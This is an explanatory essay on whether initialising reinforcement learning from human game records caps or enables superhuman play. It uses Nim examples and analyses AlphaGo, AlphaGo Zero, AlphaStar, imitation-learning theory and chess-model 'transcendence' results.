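# Does Starting from Human Data Limit or Enable Superhuman Strategies in Reinforcement Learning?

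## Policies, imitation and self-play: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. The program can start with random behaviour, or it can first learn to imitate people by training on records of what they did.

Two results from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seem to support opposite answers to whether a program should start from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games, then won 100 games to 0 against an earlier AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games and had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement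 learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) described AlphaStar, a program for the strategy video game StarCraft II that started from human games and reached the top human league. A version trained without human data rated below the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot.

So human data looks like a handicap in one case and a necessity in the other. Whether the two results conflict depends on what "using human data" means and on what one measures, and explaining both requires defining some terms.

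### A small game

In a simple version of the game Nim, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a single heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The winning method is to always leave a multiple of four, because whatever the opponent then removes, you can bring the total for the round up to four. With seven stones in the heap, the winning move is to take three.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) sets out the standard terms for such games. The *state* is the position (here, the number of stones left), and an *action* is a move. The *reward* is the score the game returns, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing before the end. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given state, written p(a|s). A beginner who chooses at random among three moves gives each a probability of one third. In the programs discussed here, the policy is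 a neural network whose adjustable numbers, the *weights*, determine the probabilities.

A *value function* gives the expected outcome from a state if both players follow a particular policy from there on, so the value depends on the policy as well as the state. With seven stones, if both players move at random, the value for the player to move is about 0.05, barely better than a coin toss. If both play perfectly, it is +1.

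Suppose a Nim club's records show that, with seven stones, its members took one stone 50% of the time, two stones 40% of the time, and three stones only 10% of the time. *Imitation learning*, or supervised learning on human play, trains a policy to predict what humans did in the same situation. A network trained on these records ends up close to the same percentages, so it reproduces the club's mistake.

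RL starts from the program's own games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the original AlphaGo paper, give formulas for both kinds of training, and the two are almost the same:

imitation: change in weights ∝ gradient of log p(a|s), where a is the human's move

RL: change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(a|s), where a is the program's move and z is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss

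Imitation makes every recorded move more likely, while RL makes a move more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. But RL can only reinforce a move that the program has played, so a Nim player that never takes three from seven will never learn that this move wins. *Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best. The simplest method in Plaat's book is to play the best-looking move 90% of the time and another move at random the remaining 10%.

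RL in a two-player game also needs an opponent. In *self-play* the opponent is the current or an earlier version of the learner. AlphaGo's policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself to avoid overfitting to its current policy.

Self-play can start from random play if the results of random games help distinguish good moves from bad ones, as they do in one-heap Nim. If you take three from a heap of seven and both sides then play at random, you win two-thirds of the games, compared with about 46% if you take one and about 44% if you take two. Enough random games therefore reveal the right move, and the improved policy becomes the opponent in the next round.

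Starting from random weights, without human examples, is called *tabula rasa* learning, although the system still has some built-in knowledge. AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go, which it used to look ahead. Its designers also matched the network to the board's 19×19 grid and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change the game.

Self-play can fail even in games with simple rules. Full Nim has several heaps, and good play depends on a parity calculation across all of them. *Impartial Games* (2022) tested self-play in the style of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and found that it had significant difficulty with Nim, especially on larger boards. The paper attributes this to the network's difficulty learning parity from the noisy results of self-play. It is far from obvious that human games would fix this, and a program trained without human data can fail for reasons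 that have little to do with the lack of it.

### Measuring strength and distance

The usual measure of playing strength is the *Elo* rating. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning. If A and B are the ratings of two players, the first player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A 200-point advantage gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. Ratings from different pools of players are not comparable, and sometimes the formula differs too. Vinyals and colleagues use e (about 2.718) instead of 10 for AlphaStar's internal ratings, so a 200-point advantage there gives only about 62%.

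A single number also can't show who beats whom. Vinyals and colleagues counted around three million rock-paper-scissors cycles among the StarCraft players that AlphaStar's training produced, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

To say how far a policy has moved from human play one needs a different measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a learner's policy p and a human policy q in the same state, it is

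D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

with the sum running over all the moves. Suppose that self-play has taught the Nim program to take three from seven 80% of the time. Its distance from the club's policy works out as follows.

| Move | Learner p | Club q | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.16 |
| Take two | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.14 |
| Take three | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.66 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.36 |

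Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Nearly all of the divergence here comes from the one move that the learner favours and the humans rarely played. If the club had taken three only once in a thousand games, that row would rise to 5.35. If it had never done so, the divergence would be infinite. A *KL penalty* subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward during training, so it penalises the learner most for moves that people rarely played.

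### Where human data enters

To say that a program "used human data" settles very little, because the data can enter in at least six places.

- Initial weights. The designers train a network to imitate people and then start RL from that network. AlphaGo and AlphaStar both began this way. If nothing else in the training refers to human play, RL is free to move as far from it as the rewards lead.
- A KL penalty during RL. AlphaStar paid a cost throughout training whenever its action probabilities differed from those of its human-imitating version. The pull towards human play never stopped.
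- Rewards for following human strategies. For part of its training AlphaStar drew a strategy from a human game, such as the first twenty buildings and units that the player made, and earned extra reward for staying close to it.
- The prior in a search. AlphaGo looked ahead through possible continuations before it moved, and a network trained on human games told it which moves to examine first. Human data can thus shape play at the moment of decision as well as in training.
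- Hand-made input features. People can describe the position to the network in terms that they find useful. A Nim program might receive the remainder after dividing the heap by four, which all but gives the game away. This is human knowledge without a single human game.
- The choice of opponents. According to DeepMind (2019), the league of programs in which AlphaStar trained started only with agents that had learned by imitation. Some of its sparring partners also went back to their human-imitating weights from time to time. A learner's rewards depend on whom it has to beat.

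Human data can also influence an agent less visibly, through the design of its network. Vinyals and colleagues chose and tuned the parts of AlphaStar's network by how well they performed in supervised learning on human games. Even a version trained without human games would therefore use a design selected for its performance on them.

These routes can have opposite effects, so when a program combines several of them, its results don't reveal which one mattered. AlphaGo Master, the strongest program before AlphaGo Zero, used both initial weights trained on human data and hand-made features. AlphaStar used at least four of the six routes.

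### The ceiling claim and the scaffold claim

The *ceiling claim* is that starting a system from human data leaves it weaker or less inventive than it would otherwise have been. The *scaffold claim* is that without human data, the system would not find enough reward to learn at all within a feasible budget.

The word "ceiling" comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper, in which Silver and colleagues wrote that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling" on the performance of systems trained to replicate human decisions. That is a natural worry about pure imitation. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's public account of the work, went further and attributed the program's advantage over earlier versions to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But the earlier versions also trained by self-play after imitation, so they could unlearn what was wrong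 in the human games. The harder question, and the one at issue here, is whether a human start still limits a program after self-play.

The scaffold claim is about exploration, and it is much stronger for some games than for others. Two Go players who move at random will eventually finish a game, and the rules determine a winner, so there is always some reward to learn from. In StarCraft, a player has about 10^26 possible choices at each step, and a useful plan may need thousands of steps in the right order. Vinyals and colleagues argue that naive exploration has almost no chance of finding such a plan.

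Both claims compare a system with a version of itself that started differently, and the result can depend on what one measures.

One measure is final strength with unlimited compute. On this measure, theory gives little support to the claim that human data imposes a ceiling, at least for simple learners. Plaat notes that the basic algorithms provably converge to the correct values if they sample every state and action often enough. Silver and colleagues say something similar of tree search, whose choices approach optimal play as the number of simulations grows. Where such guarantees hold, the starting point does not affect the final result. Human data can then do permanent harm only if something preserves its influence, such as a KL penalty that is never removed or a network that has lost the ability to change. The guarantees do not extend to large neural networks, though, and Plaat describes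 a comprehensive theory of RL with such networks as future work. Compute is also limited in practice, and the evidence for better "asymptotic performance" in the AlphaGo Zero paper comes from training runs of about three and forty days.

Experiments measure strength at a fixed training budget, so the winner can depend on when the experiment stops. The network that learned from human games was ahead of AlphaGo Zero at first but fell behind within a day. AlphaStar's failure without human data is also a fixed-budget result, from a simplified setup that ended after ten billion training steps.

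Systems of equal strength can find different strategies. With eight stones on the table, every Nim move loses against a perfect opponent. A program that started from the club's records might keep taking one stone from eight, because no other move would earn it more reward, while a program that started from random play might take three. Their results against perfect opponents would be the same. In a game as large as Go, such differences can be interesting in themselves, and Silver and Hassabis credit AlphaGo Zero with unconventional strategies and creative new moves as well as a higher rating.

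A variation on Nim shows how both claims can be true of one system. A learner faces twenty Nim positions in a row, each with three legal moves, only one of which wins. It receives a reward of 1 if it finds all twenty winning moves and 0 otherwise. A random policy succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts. A policy copied from good players, who find the winning move four times in five, succeeds about once in 87. With a budget of a million attempts each, the scaffold claim is correct, because the copied policy starts with more than 11,000 successes to learn from and the random policy almost certainly has none.

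A permanent KL penalty, with weight β, would keep the human-started learner near the people it copied. The best policy it could then reach is exactly the human probability of each sequence of moves multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.25, that policy solves the whole puzzle only 39% of the time, however long the training lasts. A learner with a random start and no penalty would approach 100%, given enough billions of attempts. So the ceiling claim is correct too, for the same system on a longer horizon. It also depends on the strength of the penalty, because with β at 0.1 the limit rises to 99.6%.

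AlphaStar may be a real case of this kind. Vinyals and colleagues found human data critical to its performance. They also note that its interface let it select units anywhere on the map, and target places outside its camera view more accurately than people can. It did not seem to exploit either ability, which they attribute to the human prior, the action probabilities it learned from human games. They base this on the impression of a professional player on their team.

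## How far copying human play can take a system

The claim that human data sets a ceiling looks strongest for a program trained only to imitate human play, with no RL afterwards. Such a program gets no feedback on whether its moves win, so it can learn only from the human games.

Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a study of learning StarCraft II from recorded games alone, write the training objective as

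loss = −Σ ln p(a|s)

The sum runs over all the recorded human actions, and training reduces it. If humans in some situation choose action a with probability q(a), the average loss there, called the *cross-entropy*, is

−Σ q(a) × ln p(a) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the human choices, which measures how varied they are, and the network cannot change it. D is the KL divergence, now with the human policy as the first argument and the learner's as the second. It is zero only when the two policies match, so the best possible imitator reproduces the human percentages exactly, including those for mistakes.

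In the Nim club example, this objective strongly favours copying mistakes. With seven stones in the heap, a network that matches the club's move frequencies of 50%, 40% and 10% has an average loss of 0.94. A network that gave 98% to the winning move and 1% to each of the others would almost never make a mistake, but its loss would be 4.15.

A network trained on many players' games learns the average of their policies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a program that samples its moves from this average can't beat the best player in the data, at least if all the players face the same situations equally often. Its expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards, which can't exceed the best player's.

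### Small errors in long games

No real network matches the human percentages perfectly, and in a long game small mismatches can do a lot of damage. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on it:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total cost of an episode, with each step costing between 0 and 1. π* is the expert's policy, π is the copy, and T is the number of steps. ε is the rate at which the copy departs from the expert in situations the expert reaches. T is squared because an error can happen at any of the T steps, and each error can lead to situations absent from the data, where the copy may go wrong at every remaining step.

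If an imitator errs once in a thousand moves and plays only bad moves after its first error, it will make an average of about 0.8 bad moves in a 40-move game and 3.2 in an 80-move game. If it recovered immediately after each error, the averages would be 0.04 and 0.08.

This is a worst case, although some examples reach it. An imitator trained on ordinary human games should do somewhat better, because the records include many mistakes and how people played on after them. An imitator that loses a pawn is often still in the kind of position that the data covers.

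How well imitation works also depends on the network. Earlier theory had shown that if a network can represent the expert exactly, standard imitation has a guarantee that does not weaken as episodes get longer. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when the network can't represent the expert exactly, errors can grow with episode length, and that no objective that simply adds up a loss for each step avoids the problem entirely.

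Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The network plays, an expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the network trains again with those answers added. This requires an expert who is available during training, so a database of old games is not enough.

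### Why the most common move can beat every teacher

A program that imitates human play may play better than the average human, because it does not have to choose moves in the same proportions as humans do.

Suppose each position in a set of chess positions has one best move and six plausible mistakes. Every player in the data finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the six mistakes at random. A network trained on their games learns to give the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. If it samples from these probabilities, it finds the best move as often as the players did, but if it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best move every time.

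If the players share a misconception, they might still find the best move 40% of the time but make the same tempting mistake 50% of the time.

| | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 40% | 40% |
| Most popular mistake | 10% | 50% |
| Other five mistakes, together | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy when sampling | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy of the most common move | 100% | 0% |

Always playing the most common move amounts to a plurality vote among the players. The vote picks the best move wherever that move is more popular than any single mistake, even if most players get the position wrong. Real games presumably also contain positions where the players share a mistake that is more popular than the best move. If these make up a fraction f of positions, the vote is right in the remaining 1 − f, so in this example it beats every player as long as f is below 60%.

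Programs usually choose between sampling and voting with a setting called the *temperature*, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as the temperature approaches 0 the probability of the most common move approaches 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would make an imitator of the Nim club play the winning move less often, 2.4% of the time instead of 10%.

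### Chess programs that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. They trained three transformers, the type of network used in language models, one each on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data contained only the text of the games, with no board and no rules. Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The results gave it a rating on Lichess's scale.

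At a temperature of 0.001, the models with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although another passage in the paper puts the first nearer 1450. Even at 1450, the first model would be expected to score about 93% against the highest-rated players in its training data. Both models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model with a cap of 1500 never exceeded its cap.

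Much of the improvement came from relatively few positions. In 100 games by the 1000-cap model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the voting explanation. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and the vote removes blunders that few of them share. The model still had plenty of weaknesses, though, and its moves matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

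Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity in the data. In positions common enough to compare, the players' choices varied most in the games with a rating cap of 1000 and least in those with a cap of 1500. They hypothesize that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models, and the diversity measure leaves out most of the middle of the game. Both of the successful models also stopped at around 1500, so part of the pattern could be due to a limit on how well fairly small networks can play without a board.

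A follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives cleaner evidence for the role of independent errors. It replaced the chess players with 100 simulated experts who wrote about fictional entities. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but close to 20% when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

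The same paper describes how a system that copies experts can avoid misconceptions most of them share. If experts write more often about what they know, the correct answer can be the most common one in the data even though most experts would get it wrong. Something similar may happen in chess, since players who specialise in an opening play it more often and supply more of the data about it.

Real players seem to share mistakes. Maia-2 is a chess network that predicts the moves of players at a given rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's top prediction is a blunder for the weakest players and the best move for strong players. If Maia-2 is right about the weakest players, a vote among them would choose the blunder in every one of these positions. Jiao and colleagues selected the positions for this pattern, so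 the total does not show how common it is in ordinary play.

Maia-2 illustrates another way to exceed the average teacher, which is to train on everyone's games, label each with the player's rating, and set a high rating during play. The network seems to retain much of the information it needs to find good moves even when it imitates beginners. When imitating players rated below 1200, it found the best move in only 14% of these positions, but retraining just its final layer to choose the best move raised that to 83%.

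### Learning from the winners

Without ratings, the results of the games can still separate better play from worse. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) uses the term filtered behavioural cloning for imitating only the episodes with the highest rewards. In a game with a winner and a loser, that means copying the winner's moves. By Bayes' rule, the imitator then learns

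p(a|s, win) = p(a|s) × P(win|s, a) / P(win|s)

A move becomes more common after filtering if it wins more often than the other moves people make in the same situation.

Filtering for wins helps more when the result depends more on the move. If the Nim club's members played perfectly after the first move from seven stones, only those who took three would win, and the filtered records would contain only that move. If they played the rest of the game at random, filtering would raise that move's share from 10% to just 14%. Taking one stone would still be the most common choice, so a vote among the winners would also pick the wrong move. In long games with many errors on both sides, winning is weak evidence that any single move was good.

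Filtering also reduces the amount of training data. Mathieu and colleagues measured the effect of this loss in StarCraft II by training imitators on different selections of games and testing them against a built-in bot. The ratings in the table are StarCraft's own, and a record is one player's side of a game.

| Training data | Records | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players rated above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
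| Players rated above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players rated above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Players rated above 3500, then wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Training only on the better examples produced worse players, because there were too few of those examples. Training first on all players and then on strong winners worked best. The comparison does not isolate the effect of winning, since the final stage also raised the rating threshold. The team also had the resources to train only one model for each selection. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 added another four or five percentage points for the imitators trained on all the data, with or without the final stage.

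AlphaStar's designers had used the same two-stage recipe. Vinyals and colleagues report that further training on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6200 raised the imitator's win rate against the built-in "Elite" bot from 87% to 96%. The resulting agents were still rated between about 3500 and 3950, far below the winners they had copied. Compounding errors could produce this kind of gap.

In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess network on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated 1800 or higher. The network plays the legal move it scores highest, without search, and it reached 1837 on Stockfish's rating scale. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised its rating to 1890. Stockfish's scale differs from Lichess's, so these figures don't show whether the network surpassed the players it learned from. Badanin also cites a transformer that reached a Lichess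 rating of 2895 without search after learning from Stockfish's evaluations of moves. Networks of this type can therefore play much better than most people if they learn from a stronger player.

### Moves that no human plays

Temperature and filtering both reweight the human probabilities, so a move with a probability of zero stays at zero. If everyone in the Nim club always took one or two stones from seven, neither changing the temperature nor selecting winning games would produce the winning move.

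This limit applies to single moves, and an imitator can still combine moves that people often play into a game that no human would play. Players who find the best move 40% of the time would find twenty in a row about once in 90 million attempts. If their errors were spread across many different moves, the best move would still be the most common one, and a program that always played the most common move would find all twenty every time.

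The limit is less strict for neural networks than for the formulas, because networks generalise to situations they have not seen. In another experiment, Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that no single expert could answer, because each required combining two facts known to different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with about 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. This still recombines what the experts knew, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover "skill discovery".

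Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. Their gains came from copying weak players and had disappeared by the time the rating cap reached 1500, so they give little reason to expect a program that imitates grandmasters to surpass them. Imitation can clearly exceed average human strength. But if people consistently overlook a good move, their games contain almost no evidence that it is good, and a program has to get that evidence elsewhere.

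## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero compared

Long before AlphaGo, Gerald Tesauro built two backgammon programs: Neurogammon, which learned from expert moves, and TD-Gammon, which learned by self-play. Czech (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, puts TD-Gammon slightly below the best human players after 1.5 million games against itself. TD-Gammon still used human knowledge, since Silver and colleagues list it among the earlier self-play programs that relied on hand-made input features. The AlphaGo versions are similarly hard to compare because they differ in many ways besides their use of human games.

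### Four versions of AlphaGo

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero was the last of the four versions to appear.

All four versions chose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by simulating many possible continuations, and used neural networks to guide the search. Fan and Lee had one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, while Master and Zero had a single network for both jobs. Fan, Lee and Master also used *rollouts*, in which the program quickly plays a position out to the end of the game to see who wins.

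| | Fan | Lee | Master | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hand-made features | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Networks | Two, convolutional | Two, convolutional, larger | One, residual | One, residual |
| Search used to improve the policy during RL | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware during play | 176 GPUs | 48 TPUs | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |
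| Elo | 3,144 | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position on the board. A residual network adds shortcuts that let information skip layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips Google designed for neural networks.

Master and Zero also learned by a different kind of RL. Under the original AlphaGo's formula, every move in a won game becomes more likely, including the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero gets a separate target for each move. In every position of a self-play game, the search starts from the network's move probabilities p and produces new probabilities π, which are usually much better because they take the simulated continuations into account. Training then reduces

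loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a)

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. The full formula has another term that keeps the weights small. The second part is the cross-entropy from imitation learning, but the program's own search provides the target instead of a human expert. The retrained network makes the next search stronger, which produces better targets.

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. Its designers mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities for the current position so that the program would sometimes try moves it rated as bad.

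### The 2017 results

Silver and colleagues compared this run with a network that learned to imitate players on KGS, an online Go server. The two networks had the same design and nearly the same loss, with the human's move in place of π. The self-play program overtook the imitator within 24 hours. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book about these methods, puts the crossover at about 20 hours and the self-play program's eventual lead at 500 Elo points, or an expected score of about 95%. The imitator still predicted human moves better.

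AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee's level after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same time limits as Lee Sedol's match. A second run used a network with twice as many residual blocks and lasted about 40 days. The resulting program, rated 5,185, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

The last score fits the ratings. Zero's lead over Master was 327 points, so its expected score was

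1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) ≈ 87%

Luck alone would typically shift the result of 100 games by about three points. The agreement between the ratings and the match result is reassuring, because the ratings come mainly from games with five seconds per move, while each player in the match had two hours. The paper's rating formula uses e instead of 10, which would predict a win rate of only 69%. This is probably a mistake, since the paper also says that a 200-point gap means a 75% chance of winning, which is true only with 10.

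A score of 100–0 is harder to convert into a rating gap. A program that wins 97% of its games against an opponent still has about a 5% chance of winning 100 in a row, so the result is compatible with any gap above roughly 600 points.

Silver and colleagues conclude that pure RL needs "just a few more hours to train" than learning from expert games. Those hours understate the extra computation, because DeepMind ran many games in parallel. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds per move amount to some 12 years of play, which DeepMind fitted into three days. On the same assumptions, the 20 hours that self-play needed to overtake the network trained on expert games represent more than three years of play. That network reached the same level without playing any training games, so human data saved a great deal of computation, even though it shortened training by less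 than a day.

### What the comparisons isolate

None of these results compares a human start with a random start while holding everything else equal.

The learning curves come from networks of the same design, but the human-trained network was not trained further with RL. If DeepMind had continued its training through self-play, it might have matched AlphaGo Zero a day sooner, or it might have stopped improving at a lower level. So the experiment is good evidence only that pure imitation limits playing strength.

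AlphaGo Lee used both imitation and RL, but it differed from AlphaGo Zero in every row of the table. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the network design separately. They trained four networks on the same two million games from AlphaGo Zero's self-play: one with Lee's design, one with Zero's, and two that each combined Lee's design with one of Zero's two changes. Using a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Either change alone might be enough for a 100–0 score. The gains may not carry over exactly to AlphaGo Lee, which had different training data and a different search, but they are so large that the match is very weak evidence about the effect of human games.

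AlphaGo Master's rating supports the same conclusion. Master started from human games, as AlphaGo Lee did, but was 1,119 points stronger. Zero's lead over Lee was 1,446 points, so DeepMind had achieved more than three quarters of the improvement before it removed the human data. Silver and Hassabis wrote that "the algorithmic change" made AlphaGo Zero so much more powerful, but Master used the same RL algorithm as Zero.

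That makes Master the closest comparison. It also had the same network architecture and search algorithm as Zero, and the known differences are its start from human data, its hand-made features and its rollouts. Any of these could explain the 327-point gap, and some could have raised Master's rating while others lowered it. If the features and rollouts lowered it by 400 points, the human data raised it by 73. If they instead raised it by 100, the human data lowered it by 427. Silver and colleagues do not report a version that changes only one of the three, or how long Master trained. Each program also comes from a single run, so the share of the gap due to luck is unknown.

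The gap between Master and AlphaGo Zero gives a rough upper limit on how much starting from human data hurt Master. Even if the human data accounts for the whole gap, Master was still strong enough to beat top professionals 60–0, so any ceiling the data imposed was far above human level.

### Cleaner tests in later programs

A controlled test would train the same network from two different sets of initial weights, keep the inputs, search and computing budget the same, and repeat each run several times. Later programs provide parts of this test.

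Several other projects also started from random weights and succeeded, so AlphaGo Zero's result was evidently repeatable. AlphaZero, the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) this way. Czech also describes Leela Zero, a public project to reproduce DeepMind's results in Go, and Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which beat top professionals 20–0. But the main runs of these programs had no matching runs that started from human games, so they don't show whether human games would have hurt.

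KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, provides better evidence about how much computation it takes to learn without human games. Czech estimates that DeepMind's main Go run for AlphaZero would take about 41 years on a single TPU, and KataGo's 1.4 years on a single GPU. The chips differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a post on the blog of Wu's employer, Jane Street, reports that training from zero can reach strong amateur level in a day or two on a few GPUs. Starting from human games could save at most that day or two in reaching the same level, so the scaffold claim looks weak for Go. However, some of KataGo's efficiency came from knowledge of the game. Wu trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, as well as the winner.

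CrazyAra plays crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. The version in *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) learned only from 569,537 human games, without RL. Combined with search, it beat the 2017 world champion, Justin Tan, 4–1. Tan's rating was more than 400 points above the average in the training data. Five games are a small sample, but the result suggests that search can make a model trained by imitation much stronger than most of the players it copied.

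Czech then trained CrazyAra by self-play, starting from a network that had learned from human games. One million games, generated in 18 days on three GPUs, improved its rating by roughly 370 points. CrazyAra also beat a crazyhouse version of Stockfish, with 61 wins, 36 losses and 3 draws.

The program's openings also changed. The two most popular with people, both forms of the Italian Game, quickly became rare, mainly because White won so many of the games. The Sicilian Defence became surprisingly common, which Czech suggests may be because the network had learned little about it from human games. So the program could abandon human habits, at least in its openings, after learning from human games. No KL penalty discouraged this, and the program's rating curve suggested that it was still improving when the run ended. But Czech left a run from random weights to future work, so there is no such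 run to compare the 370 points with.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Hu, Liu and Yilmaz (2025) trained a network for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, on a collection of 141,484 human games before three rounds of self-play. They started with human games to save computation, because they expected a random start to need tens or even hundreds of thousands of good self-play games, far more than they had the computing power to generate. In tests after each round, every game was a draw.

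The comparison of the two starts consists of the opening moves of one game each. The untrained network made random legal moves. The pretrained one captured a knight and gave check but lost a cannon in return, a trade that human players generally consider unfavourable. This difference would be expected before much self-play, and it does not show which program would end up stronger.

### What AlphaGo Zero discovered

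The claim that human data imposes a ceiling is also about inventing strategies, and AlphaGo Zero's training games are better evidence on that than its match scores. After 3 hours of training, the program concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. At 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory, influence and life and death (which groups of stones can survive). A game from hour 70 had several battles at once and ended in a half-point win.

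Go players study *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in the corners. Silver and colleagues recorded when five common joseki first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games, and which corner sequences it played most often at different stages of training. At 10 hours, it most often played a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it most often played a form of the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals commonly play this sequence too. Later, the program found a new variation and played that more often. Because it had already played the human sequence often, the new variation was not simply a result of never having tried what people do.

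Ladders are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training, which surprised its designers. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board and threatens to capture it at every move. Whether the chase succeeds can depend on a single stone on the far side. AlphaGo Zero probably learned ladders late because they can last for dozens of moves before the capture, and one wrong move ruins them. A teacher can explain the pattern in a minute, so human knowledge might have saved a lot of self-play.

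*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) emphasises that a program can play strongly without playing perfectly. It cites Trudeau and Bowling, who found that self-play from the normal starting position can provide too little training in important positions later in the game. AlphaGo Zero's ratings measure its strength against other programs, so they can't rule out weaknesses that none of those programs exploited.

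The AlphaGo versions that played Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, started from human data and still invented new techniques. Silver and Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo Zero's creative moves "echoed and surpassed" the novel techniques in those games. Plaat reports that some commentators called the earlier versions' most surprising moves beautiful and creative, and that human players now study them. The AlphaGo Zero paper has no timeline of corner sequences for Master, so it can't show that Zero was more inventive than Master.

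### How much was built in

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes that AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate. He describes any mind or program as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

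AlphaGo Zero started with much more than the rules of Go. As Marcus points out, its programmers also supplied the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board's structure and a procedure for exploiting the board's symmetries. The programmers also knew a lot about Go. Fan Hui, a professional Go player, was one of the paper's seventeen authors, and ten of them had worked on the original AlphaGo.

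Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick actions, but had no rules or tree search. He infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its additional structure. That is plausible, but he assumes, without testing it, that the Atari system could not have learned to play Go equally well.

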